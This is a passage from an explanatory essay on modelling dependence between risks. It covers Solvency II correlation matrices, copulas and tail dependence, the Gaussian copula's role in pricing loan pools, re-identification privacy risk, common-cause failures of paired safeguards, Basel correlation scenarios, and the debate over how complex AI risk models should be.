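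The fair comparison is between $8.98 and $7.66, a gap of 17 percent. The $6.55 is not directly comparable because two independent stresses happen together far less often than either alone, so an insurer holding enough for a 1-in-200 year would not need the full $8.98. Sun suggests that insurers simulate pairs of risks together on a small scale to check whether the matrix is reasonable.

### The matrix in EU insurance law

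Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, makes the square-root formula law. An insurer that doesn't have approval for its own model must use a standard formula, which aims at the loss that a firm would exceed in only 1 year out of 200. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) sets the correlations between the five main groups of risk:

| | Market | Default | Life | Health | Non-life |
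|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Life | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Health | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-life | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Default" here is the risk that a reinsurer or other business partner fails to pay. Its higher correlation with non-life risk makes sense because a storm that causes thousands of claims can also ruin the reinsurer.

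An insurer might need €100 million for market risk, €20 million for default, €50 million for life, €30 million for health and €80 million for non-life. These amounts add up to €280 million, but the formula gives €180 million, so the matrix reduces the total by 36 percent.

These numbers are plainly judgements, since they are round and every pair gets one of three values. The European Union's latest reform, a review directive that member states must apply from 30 January 2027, does not change the matrix. The only annex of the 2009 directive that it changes is a list of legal forms of company.

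The review did change the lower-level matrix that combines the parts of market risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) cuts the correlation between spread risk and falling interest rates from 0.5 to 0.25. Spread risk is the risk that investors demand more interest for lending to companies, which lowers the value of an insurer's bonds. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, had found that the largest falls in interest rates did not coincide with the largest rises in spreads. For an insurer with €100 million of each risk, the combined figure drops from €173 million to €158 million. The law firm Ashurst expects a meaningful reduction for insurers with large bond holdings.

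EIOPA looked at the right evidence, because a capital rule depends on whether extreme moves coincide. But extreme moves are rare by definition, and they may combine differently in the next crisis. Other correlations stay high, at 0.75 both between shares and property and between shares and spreads.

### Sklar's theorem

A copula fully describes how losses depend on each other, which a correlation alone does not. To build one, an analyst replaces each loss with its percentile, so a loss larger than 93 percent of its possible values becomes 0.93. Percentiles are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original losses. The copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles, so it contains the dependence but no information about how each loss is distributed on its own.

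Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that this split always works. Let F₁, …, Fₙ be the separate distributions, so that Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the chance that loss i is at most xᵢ. Then for any joint distribution F there is a copula C with

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

If the losses are continuous, only one copula C fits their joint distribution. *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical* calls Sklar's theorem "nearly trivial", but it is useful in practice because an analyst can fit each loss's distribution to its own data, choose a copula for the dependence, and combine them.

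Independence and the Fréchet bounds, which appeared earlier in other forms, are copulas. Independence is C(u, v) = u × v, the lower bound is max(0, u + v − 1), and the upper bound is min(u, v).

### Simulating from a Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the normal distribution. Suppose a machine breakdown causes a repair bill averaging €10,000 and lost sales averaging €50,000, both with exponential distributions, and the analyst sets the copula's correlation at 0.5. One run of the simulation goes like this:

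1. Draw two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, say 1.5 and 0.8.
2. Keep the first and mix it into the second: 0.5 × 1.5 + √(1 − 0.5²) × 0.8 = 1.44. The pair 1.5 and 1.44 now comes from normal distributions with correlation 0.5.
3. Turn each number into its percentile on the normal curve. These are 0.933 and 0.925.
4. Look up each percentile in the loss distribution that belongs to it. The 93.3rd percentile of the repair bill is €27,100, and the 92.5th percentile of lost sales is €129,800.
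5. Add them to get €156,900, then start again with new random numbers.

After many thousands of runs, the analyst can estimate the value at risk or any other risk measure from the results. With more than two risks, step 2 uses the whole correlation matrix.

For a t copula, the computer also divides both numbers by the same random quantity after step 2, and step 3 uses the t distribution instead of the normal one. When the divisor is small, both numbers become extreme together. This happens more often when a setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, is low. As ν rises, the t copula approaches the Gaussian one.

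### How copulas differ in the tails

Tail dependence measures whether extremes come together. For large losses it is

λ = the limit, as u approaches 1, of P(second loss exceeds its u-quantile, given that the first exceeds its own)

A value of 0 means that as losses become more extreme, one of them says less and less about the other. A Gaussian copula has λ = 0 for any correlation below 1. The QRM Tutorial, a set of lecture slides that accompanies McNeil, Frey and Embrechts's textbook *Quantitative Risk Management*, gives the formula for the t copula:

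λ = 2 × tᵥ₊₁(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

where tᵥ₊₁ is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. At ν = 4, λ is 0.25 for a correlation of 0.5, and still 0.08 for a correlation of 0. So two losses can be uncorrelated and yet share their worst days.

The Clayton and Gumbel copulas treat the two ends differently. The Clayton copula ties together the low ends of the distributions and the Gumbel copula the high ends. Each has a single parameter θ:

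Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with lower tail dependence 2^(−1/θ)

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−((−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ)^(1/θ)), with upper tail dependence 2 − 2^(1/θ)

Suppose two events each happen 1 time in 100, like the two safeguard failures at the start. McNeil, Frey and Embrechts give the chance of both events, with a correlation of 0.5, as 0.00129 under the Gaussian copula and 2.22 times that under the t copula with ν = 4.

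The comparison with Clayton and Gumbel needs a common yardstick, because neither has a correlation parameter. Kendall's tau serves. It is the chance that two observations rank the same way on both losses, minus the chance that they rank in opposite ways. A Gaussian or t copula with correlation 0.5 has a tau of one third, as do a Clayton copula with θ = 1 and a Gumbel copula with θ = 1.5. Over 10,000 occasions:

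| Copula | Both losses among their worst 1% | Both among their smallest 1% | λ, large losses | λ, small losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clayton | 2 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| t, ν = 4 | 29 | 29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gumbel | 42 | 7 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Perfect dependence | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The middle four rows have the same overall strength of dependence, yet the chance of a joint disaster varies among them by a factor of 20. The analyst also has to track whether the variables measure profits or losses. A Clayton copula fitted to profits, where low values are bad, predicts frequent joint disasters, but the same copula applied to losses predicts almost none.

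The gap between Gaussian and t widens for rarer events. For two 1-in-1,000 events with correlation 0.5, the factor in McNeil, Frey and Embrechts's table rises from 2.22 to 4.86. The gap also widens with more risks. The QRM Tutorial gives an example of five shares, each pair with correlation 0.5. Under a joint normal distribution, all five have one of their worst 1-in-100 days on the same day once in 51 years. Under a joint t distribution with ν = 3, this happens about once in 5 years. If the shares were independent, it would happen once in 38 million years, so even the Gaussian copula captures most of the dependence. Whether the remaining factor of ten matters depends on whether the bank could survive such a day.

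### Pricing pools of loans

Banks used the Gaussian copula on a very large scale to price pools of loans. A bank sells the rights to a pool's payments in slices called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after the others have lost their full value.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates the appeal of pooling and slicing bonds with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bottom slice loses if either bond defaults, and the top slice loses only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the top slice has a 1 percent chance of loss and the bottom slice 19 percent. A bank can then pool the bottom slices of two such pairs and slice them again. The new top slice loses only if both bottom slices do, which has probability 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 percent. If the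 two original bonds always default together, both slices have a 10 percent chance of loss, so the top slice is no safer than a single bond.

The price therefore depends on joint defaults, and there was little historical data on them. To work around this, David Li's *On Default Correlation* (2000) treated the time until each borrower defaults as a random variable, derived its distribution from the market prices of that borrower's debt, and joined these distributions with a Gaussian copula.

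Traders then simplified the correlation matrix to one number. They assumed that every pair of borrowers has the same correlation ρ, which is the same as assuming that one shared factor M, roughly the state of the economy, affects them all. Each borrower has a score

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

where M and the borrower's own luck Zᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that each borrower's own default probability p comes out right. The shared factor then changes only how often firms default together, as a tutorial called *The Gaussian copula model for portfolio credit risk* shows.

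For a given state of the economy, the defaults are independent and each has probability

p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ gives the percentile of a number on the normal curve and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With p = 5 percent and ρ = 0.2, a bad economy (M = −2) raises the default probability to 20 percent, and a good one (M = 2) lowers it to 0.2 percent. In a very large pool the share of loans that default is simply p(M), so the whole distribution of losses follows from p and ρ.

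Coval, Jurek and Stafford simulated pools of bonds with a 5 percent default probability, where investors recover half of the money from a bond that defaults. The bottom slice takes the first 6 percent of losses, the middle slice the next 6 percent, and the top slice the rest. For a very large pool of this kind, the formula gives these chances of losing money:

| Default probability | Correlation | Middle slice | Top slice |
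|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 30% | 7.3% |

The average loss on the whole pool is 2.5 percent in each of the first three rows. Correlation only moves losses between slices, and the top slice's risk rises fortyfold as ρ goes from 0.1 to 0.4.

Banks also bundled middle slices from many pools and cut the bundle into slices again. Suppose the pools are independent and the correlation inside each is 0.2. With a default probability of 5 percent, the middle slices lose 3.9 percent of their value on average, so a new top slice that loses nothing until the bundle's losses reach 12 percent looks very secure. With a default probability of 10 percent, the average loss is 16 percent, and the new top slice will probably lose money. Coval, Jurek and Stafford concluded that modest errors in the inputs were enough to give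 a top-rated security a real chance of default.

Traders also used the formula to solve for the ρ that would produce a slice's market price, much as a buyer might quote a bond by its yield. If the model were right, every slice of a pool would give the same ρ. The slices gave different values, but the market kept using the formula as a common way to quote prices.

### Did the formula cause the crash?

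In 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon called Li's model "the formula that killed Wall Street". The charge has some substance, because the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence and so understates how often the safest slices fail if defaults cluster in the extremes. Alternatives with tail dependence existed early on, and the QRM Tutorial lists one from 2001, a year after Li's paper. Li had publicly warned in 2005 about people who believed whatever came out of the model.

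Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears examined the charge in two articles in 2014, drawing on 114 interviews with people in the market. They found that many of the mathematicians in banks were highly critical of the model, and some hardly regarded it as a proper model, but nearly all went on using it. MacKenzie and Spears explain this by the formula's uses within and between firms, which a better copula would also have had to serve. The formula let traders agree on prices, supplied inputs to the systems that controlled risk, and, most importantly, let a desk record the profit on a deal at once, which affected bonuses.

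The inputs were also wrong. The worst losses came from pools of mortgage bonds, and a nationwide fall in house prices raised both the default probabilities and the correlations far above what the rating agencies had assumed. In the table above, doubling the default probability does more damage to the top slice than doubling the correlation, and no choice of copula would have corrected a default probability that was set too low.

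Bernard and Vanduffel cite work that took a standard bank model of a loan portfolio and changed only the copula, keeping the exposures, default probabilities and correlations the same. The 99.5 percent value at risk could differ by a factor of up to 15. The Gaussian copula seems to have been one serious weakness among several, and people seem to have kept using it for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy.

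### How harmless attributes identify a person

The same copula works much better in a study of privacy. Companies often release records without names and argue that matching a record to a person proves little, because the data cover only a small sample of the population and someone outside the sample might have the same age, postcode and job. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculates how likely that is.

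Let p be the probability that a random person has exactly the combination of attributes in a record, and n the size of the population. The chance that nobody else shares the combination is

P(unique) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Someone who picks one of the matching people at random is right with an average probability of

P(correct match) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (n × p)

In a population of one million, if one person in a million has a given combination, it is unique with probability 0.37 and a match is correct with probability 0.63. If one person in ten million has it, the probabilities rise to 0.90 and 0.95.

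The frequency p of a combination of attributes is hard to estimate. Counting doesn't work because a sample contains most combinations once or never, and multiplying the separate frequencies ignores the dependence between attributes. Suppose 5 percent of a town's people are students and 4 percent live in a postcode where nearly everyone is a student. Multiplying gives a frequency of 1 in 500 for students living in that postcode, but the true figure is close to 1 in 25. Pensioners living there are far rarer than the product of the two frequencies. A score that treats each attribute separately would therefore overstate the student's risk and understate the pensioner's.

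Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye fitted a distribution to each attribute separately and joined these distributions with a Gaussian copula. Fifteen attributes need only 105 correlations, while a table of every combination would have more cells than there are people. Across 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen unique person than to one who is not unique ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98 percent of Americans correctly in any dataset.

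That figure assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes and that the records contain no errors. The model also has a weakness, because correlations require ordered values and categories such as occupation have no order until the analyst imposes one. But the researchers could test the result against populations in which they knew who was unique, whereas nobody pricing mortgage pools in 2006 had a comparable record of national housing slumps.

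In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (2025), the same three researchers moved from modelling each attribute to a two-parameter model that predicts how the share of people correctly identified changes as the population grows. A small experiment can therefore forecast results at full scale. The model also covers machine-learning matching, such as face recognition. It fitted 476 such curves closely and did much better than rules of thumb based on how much information the attributes carry.

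### An AI pipeline with invented inputs

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses copulas to model a company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier compares the pipeline without AI, with AI doing the picking, and with AI at all three stages. Because data on AI failures are scarce, the inputs are assumptions, some borrowed from similar processes. Perrier assumes, for example, that the AI picker takes 8 units of time on average instead of 10, but that in 2 percent of cases its time is drawn from a distribution with a very long tail.

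A Gaussian copula links the three stages, and a simulation adds up the results:

| Scenario | Average | Chance of exceeding 30 | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI picking | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI throughout | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |

The last row shows why the choice of measure matters. Full automation has the lowest value at risk but the highest expected shortfall, because its rare failures are severe and lie beyond the 95 percent line.

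The table doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because the separate distributions change from row to row. Isolating it would take two runs with the same distributions and different copulas. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent value at risk in the first row would be about 39 if the three stages were independent, so the assumed dependence seems to raise it by a tenth.

The total also adds a forecast error in percent to two durations, and since errors can be negative, a forecast that is too low makes the pipeline look faster. The forecast error accounts for about 90 percent of the variance in the first row if the stages are independent. The AI system's rare "extreme" forecast errors average 3.74, which is smaller than its ordinary errors, whose standard deviation is 10.

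Perrier also runs the three scenarios through a Markov chain. In that model, full automation raises the 95 percent value at risk from 91 to 167, whereas the value fell in the copula model. The two models measure different totals and use different invented numbers, so the example shows how to set up such an analysis but provides no reliable evidence about AI in logistics.

### Too few bad days

Analysts usually fit a copula to real data in two steps. The QRM Tutorial describes replacing each observation with its rank, which gives approximate percentiles without assuming any distribution, and then finding the copula parameters that make those percentiles most likely. Fitting in steps takes much less computing than fitting everything at once. For 100 normally distributed risks and a copula with one parameter, it replaces a single search over 201 unknowns with 100 searches over two unknowns and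 one search over one.

A quicker way to estimate the correlations for a Gaussian or t copula is to calculate Kendall's tau for each pair of risks and convert it with ρ = sin(π × tau / 2). Estimating pair by pair can produce a matrix that no set of risks could have. For example, if A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with C, they can't have a correlation of 0 with each other. Standard methods replace such a matrix with a similar one that is possible.

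All of these methods draw mostly on ordinary days, which make up nearly all of the data. Bernard and Vanduffel point out that a joint normal distribution can fit a dataset well overall but predict simultaneous extremes poorly. They add that there are always levels beyond which no observations exist, so the choice of tail dependence is partly arbitrary. More flexible copulas need richer data.

Under the Gaussian copula, two shares with correlation 0.5 should both have one of their worst 1-in-100 results on an average of 1.3 days in 1,000, or about four years of prices. Under the t copula with ν = 4, the average is 2.9 days. If the days are independent of one another, the chance of seeing exactly two such days is 23 percent under either copula, so a record with two joint extremes gives no reason to prefer one copula to the other. An insurer whose rules concern the worst year in 200 has even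 less evidence, because a century of records would contain such a year less than half the time.

The analyst still has to choose between the two copulas. With one, the two shares crash together about once in 775 days, and with the other about once in 350 days.

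## Deciding whether to model dependence

Modelling dependence takes time and data, whether the method is a copula, a beta factor, a Bayesian network or something else, so it is worth doing only if the result could change a decision. If a bank would hold the same capital whether two shares crash together every 775 days or every 350, its analyst doesn't need to find out which copula is right.

### Six questions

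An assessor can usually settle the matter with six questions, starting with the ones that need no data.

1. Is the score for ranking systems or for checking one against a limit? A ranking survives errors that affect every system alike, but a limit requires the right absolute number.
2. Does the average loss matter, or the very bad outcomes? If the separate losses simply add, dependence leaves the average unchanged and the assessor can stop here.
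3. Does the harm require several failures together? If any one failure is enough, assuming independence overstates the risk slightly when dependence is positive, which is usually acceptable.
4. Does a known mechanism link the failures, such as a shared power supply, supplier, maintenance crew or set of training data? If a careful search finds none, independence is a reasonable starting point.
5. Would the decision change between the lowest and the highest possible dependence? The Fréchet bounds give that range from the separate probabilities alone.
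6. Can anyone estimate the link, from records, joint tests or expert judgement? If not, the assessor has to decide on the basis of the upper bound or ask for a different design.

Assuming independence can put systems in the wrong order when their parts share causes of failure to different degrees. Suppose system A has two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, independently of each other. System B has two that each fail 1 time in 200, but with a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. Both safeguards fail 0.0001 of the time in A and 0.00052 of the time in B, so B is about five times worse. An assessor who assumed independence for both systems would instead calculate 0.000025 for B and judge it four times safer than A.

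### The two safeguards with a limit

Now take the original pair of safeguards, which each fail 1 time in 100, and suppose a regulator requires that both fail no more than 0.0005 of the time. This is an absolute limit on a rare outcome that takes two failures, so the first three questions give no reason to stop. If the safeguards also run on the same power supply, the fourth doesn't either. The fifth depends on these figures:

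| Assumption about the link | Chance that both fail | Limit of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0001 | Passes |
| Beta of 0.02 | 0.0003 | Passes |
| Beta of 0.04 | 0.00049 | Just passes |
| Beta of 0.1 | 0.0011 | Fails |
| Highest possible dependence | 0.01 | Fails |

The decision changes within the possible range of beta, so somebody has to study the link between the two safeguards. They only need to find out whether beta is above or below about 0.04. That threshold means the pair passes if the second safeguard fails in no more than 5 of every 100 cases in which the first has failed.

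Testing can show whether the pair meets the limit, but it would take about 6,000 joint tests without a double failure to show this with 95 percent confidence. Even if the two safeguards fail independently, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one double failure in that many tests. Disabling the first safeguard and watching the second is quicker, but it removes the shared cause that the test is meant to find. Records from other sites that use the same pair are more useful, because 59 failures of the first safeguard, with the second working every time, would give the same confidence as the 6,000 tests.

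If nobody can estimate the dependence between the two safeguards, engineers can make one of them reliable enough that the dependence doesn't affect whether the pair passes. The chance that both fail can't exceed the smaller of their separate failure probabilities, so the pair passes once either one fails less than 1 time in 2,000. If the assessor trusts a beta of 0.1, roughly halving both failure rates is enough.

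### Screening in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has far too many components for analysts to study every possible shared cause, so US guidance has them screen first. The NRC takes its definition of a common-cause component group from a guidance document called NUREG/CR-5485. The members of a group are usually similar in their task, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings, and have a high potential for failing together. Screening then works roughly like this:

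1. The analyst looks for groups of components with such features in common and sets aside those that share nothing important.
2. Each remaining group gets one shared event that disables all its members, with a deliberately high probability, such as a beta of 0.1.
3. The analyst recalculates the risk of the whole system and keeps the crude figure for any group that hardly affects the result.
4. Only the groups that still matter get a detailed study of their failure records, causes and defences.

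In Jahanian's shut-off system, for example, a beta of 0.1 gives the two valves a shared failure probability of 655 per million and the three sensors 88 per million. With these values, the system's failure probability is about 780 per million. If the limit is 1,000 per million, the system passes without anyone collecting data on shared causes. If the limit is 500, the sensors can keep the crude beta of 0.1, but the valves need a proper study, and the system passes if their beta is below about 0.057.

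High screening values cause problems if they stay in the final answer. In the example, the sensors' crude figure takes up a sixth of the limit of 500. NRC staff have warned that overestimating shared failures could affect regulatory decisions, for instance by directing money to a problem that is smaller than it appears.

### What financial firms told their supervisors

The Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, interviewed firms in North America, Europe and the Pacific between April and September 2009. Its report, *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010), shows what happens when firms skip the first question.

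Most firms had built their models to divide capital among business lines, which requires only estimates of relative risk. They later used the same models to judge whether the whole firm held enough capital, which requires accurate absolute figures for extreme years. Few users of the models believed that an event with a modelled probability of 0.1 percent would happen once in 1,000 years.

Many firms, especially insurers, said linear correlation was a poor guide to joint extremes. Some had raised their correlations to allow for a crisis. One participant objected that even a correlation of 1 might not capture how strongly market losses and loan losses interact, since the same underlying factors drive both. The annuity in the previous section has the same problem.

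Some insurers had moved to scenarios instead. They simulated 10,000 or more possible events and, for each one, added up the losses across many parts of the business. A hurricane or a recession links the losses directly, so insurers don't have to specify a correlation between them. Managers found scenarios easier to discuss than copulas. Choosing the events and their probabilities is difficult and takes a great deal of judgement.

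Firms often started to model dependence only after losing money to it. One insurer said that the first attack on the World Trade Center, in the 1990s, led it to add up its exposure to a single building across different kinds of insurance. The fourth question is meant to find such links before a loss, and in this case a list of policies by address would have been enough.

The Joint Forum also found that measured diversification, the reduction in total risk from holding different risks, depended on choices that have no effect on real risk, such as how a firm divides its risks into categories. Under the square-root formula, for example, a single risk of €100 million needs €100 million of capital, but splitting it on paper into two risks of €50 million with a correlation of 0.25 lowers the requirement to €79 million. Supervisors were sceptical of the firms' figures, and the Joint Forum warned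 that tying required capital to a firm's own model gives the firm a reason to look for more diversification.

Most of the firms said their methods had performed adequately in the financial crisis and needed only small changes. The Joint Forum found no evidence that the models had contributed to any failures, although it also wrote that the crisis had revealed some failure in aggregation methods. Firms that survived to answer questions in 2009 probably judged their methods more favorably than those that had collapsed would have.

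### Three sets of correlations

Banking rules have changed since that survey. Banks that use their own models for market risk now calculate expected shortfall. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, they calibrate it to the most severe 12 months of stress in the data. This addresses part of the firms' complaint that ordinary days dominate the estimates.

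The standard method, for banks without an approved model, has changed too. In 2010 it added up the capital for each type of market risk, such as interest rates and shares. It still adds across types, but within each type the bank applies the square-root formula with prescribed correlations. Because correlations may rise or fall in a crisis, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* makes the bank repeat the calculation with higher and lower correlations and hold the largest of the three totals. BIS's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* gives the adjustments to each prescribed correlation ρ:

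High: 1.25 × ρ, but at most 1

Low: the larger of 2 × ρ − 1 and 0.75 × ρ

Here is the effect on two positions of €100 million each, in millions of euros:

| Positions | Prescribed ρ | Low | Prescribed | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose in the same market move | 0.5 | 166 | 173 | 180 |
| One gains when the other loses | 0.5 | 112 | 100 | 87 |
| One gains when the other loses | 0.9 | 63 | 45 | 0 |

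Higher correlation raises the risk for a bank whose positions all point the same way and lowers it for one whose positions offset each other. A bank with thousands of positions can't easily tell which case applies, so it calculates capital under all three correlation scenarios. The last row shows why the low adjustment has two parts. For correlations above 0.8, it doubles the gap between the correlation and 1, which raises the capital for an offsetting pair by 41 percent. Otherwise a bank could hold almost no capital against two positions that have nearly always cancelled out.

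The method needs no new data, but it moves every correlation in the same direction. Suppose a bank holds the pair in the first row in shares and the pair in the second row in commodities. The three totals are €278 million, €273 million and €267 million, and the bank must hold the largest. If correlations rose among shares and fell among commodities, the bank would need €292 million. The method also tests only linear correlation, so it can miss the cases described earlier in which losses combine badly at a moderate correlation.

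### The case against more modelling

A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might be dependent. Five parameters have 10 pairs, and ten have 45. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use this growth to argue for small models.

They write that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it from detection, so these steps of an attack become easier together. But they warn that modelling the links may add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them. Workshop participants also doubted that the available data justify more complex models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

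The objection is strong when guessed parameters replace something sound, such as an upper bound, but weaker when they replace an assumption of independence. Suppose experts can say only that the beta of the two safeguards lies between 0.01 and 0.3, so that the chance of losing both lies between 0.0002 and 0.003. That range is wide, but the experts were already this uncertain before beta was added to the model. Assuming independence sets beta to zero, which is below any value they considered plausible.

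As in the first question, Jackson and colleagues match the model to its use. Deciding which safeguards to fund first may need only rough estimates, while enforcing a limit may need cautious assumptions and upper bounds. They add that many current methods cover only some of the possible scenarios, so they may give only lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit but not that it stays within one.

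They also suggest running several simple models and comparing the results. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, which is often enough to choose between the safeguards. This works only if the models don't share a mistake. Five models that all assume independence may give similar results only because of that assumption.

### How much data an interaction needs

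Gelman (2018) calculates how much more data it takes to estimate an interaction than a main effect, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In the study he considers, half the people get a treatment, and each group is half men and half women. The main effect is the average difference the treatment makes, and the interaction is the difference between its effect on men and its effect on women.

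The factor of 16 comes from a larger standard error and a smaller effect. The interaction compares two differences, each measured on half the people, so its standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) is twice that of the main effect. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the ratio for the main effect, and making the two ratios equal takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

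A study large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting such an interaction. When it does find one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size. An assessor who searches a small dataset for interactions and adds the significant ones to a score will therefore tend to overstate them.

The factor depends heavily on the assumed size. Gelman (2023), in a follow-up post, compares three cases with the same average effect:

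| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

Trials also need larger samples to detect smaller interactions. For a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a sample of 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6, 2,656 for one of 0.3 and 10,624 for one of 0.15.

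The last row of the table resembles the combinations that worry security specialists, where one attribute does little harm unless another is present. Such interactions are the easiest to detect, so 16 is too pessimistic for them. But the calculation assumes that all four groups are the same size. If only 1 system in 100 has both attributes, that small group limits the precision of the estimate, however many other systems the assessor includes.

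### The case for modelling dependence

Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. They want risk estimates to follow the causal links between the steps of a scenario, so that analysts can see which steps depend on one another. They outline one possible arrangement in which regulators require developers to model scenarios, including how events depend on one another, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

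If regulators do set such limits, the question of whether to model dependence is hard to avoid. The two safeguards meet a limit of 0.0005 if they are assumed to be independent but not with a typical beta of 0.1, so a regulator who assumed independence might approve a system that breaks the rule.

Most of the evidence that such modelling works comes from other industries. Touzet and colleagues credit it with part of the safety gains in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Those industries had decades of failure records, well-defined components and many other safety measures, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would carry over to AI.

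They also found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with fixed requirements. A fixed requirement can remove the need to estimate beta. For example, inspecting the design can show whether it meets a rule that no single fault may disable both safeguards.

Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both this paper and the workshop report, so the two do not represent opposing camps. The workshop report mostly describes obstacles to the kind of modelling that Touzet and colleagues recommend. Where a limit applies and several failures must coincide to cause harm, a rough allowance for dependence is better than none. For a ranking, or for harm that any single failure can cause, the workshop's preference for simple models seems right.

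### Asking experts about dependence

When there are no records, dependence has to be estimated by judgement. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed methods for doing this in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* and noted that data on dependence are often missing or too expensive to collect. Copula models often rely on judgement too. Clemen and Reilly (1999) acknowledged that expecting experts to assess correlations reliably "may appear to be a tall order", and tried some practical techniques in a small pilot study.

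An interviewer can ask for a correlation directly or ask a question about probabilities and convert the answer. One such question is how likely the second loss is to be above its median (its middle value) when the first is above its own. Under a Gaussian copula, an answer *P* converts to

ρ = sin(π × (P − 0.5))

An answer of 50 percent corresponds to no correlation, 67 percent to a correlation of about 0.5, and 75 percent to 0.71. The conversion magnifies small differences, so an expert who says 70 percent instead of 65 moves the correlation from 0.45 to 0.59. The conversion also depends on the copula, so it builds in an assumption the expert may never have considered.

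*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two experiments. Asking people directly for a correlation was more accurate than the other methods. People also found it easier, and it was less likely to produce mathematically inconsistent answers than some of the other methods. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging answers from several experts, or from several methods, can improve accuracy further, with diminishing returns.

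This is encouraging for quantities that vary every day, but less helpful for rare failures. For the two safeguards, the decision depends on whether the correlation is above or below 0.04, and few people have an intuition for the difference between 0.02 and 0.06. The interviewer could instead ask, "Of 100 times that the first safeguard fails, how many times will the second fail too?" An answer clearly below 5 passes, and one clearly above 5 fails. The comparison of six methods doesn't establish how well people answer questions about such rare events.

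Experts can also give impossible answers. If the first safeguard fails 5 percent of the time and the second 1 percent, the second can't be down in more than 20 percent of the cases in which the first has failed. An interviewer can calculate this limit beforehand and tell the expert the possible range. Werner et al. (2018), in *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment*, propose a newer method in which experts assess progressively smaller parts of the joint distribution, so that they can give more detail where it matters, such as in the extremes.

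Experts who estimate single quantities well do not necessarily estimate dependence well. An analyst who wants to weight experts by their record should therefore test them on dependence questions with known answers. Weighting experts this way has improved the combined estimate. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles give practical guidance for people who interview experts about dependence.

### Choosing the lightest method

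The table lists the simplest method that is adequate in each common situation. When several rows apply, the assessor needs to combine the methods.

| Situation | Lightest adequate method |
|---|---|
| Only the average matters and losses simply add | Add the expected losses |
| Ranking systems that share causes to a similar degree | A simple sum, on scales that make adding meaningful |
| Any one of several rare failures causes the harm | Add the probabilities, which can't give too low an answer |
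| A few attributes are dangerous only together | A combination rule |
| Doses of chemicals that harm the same organ | The hazard index, adjusted only where there is evidence about specific pairs |
| Several failures must coincide, and the limit lies outside the Fréchet bounds | The bounds alone |
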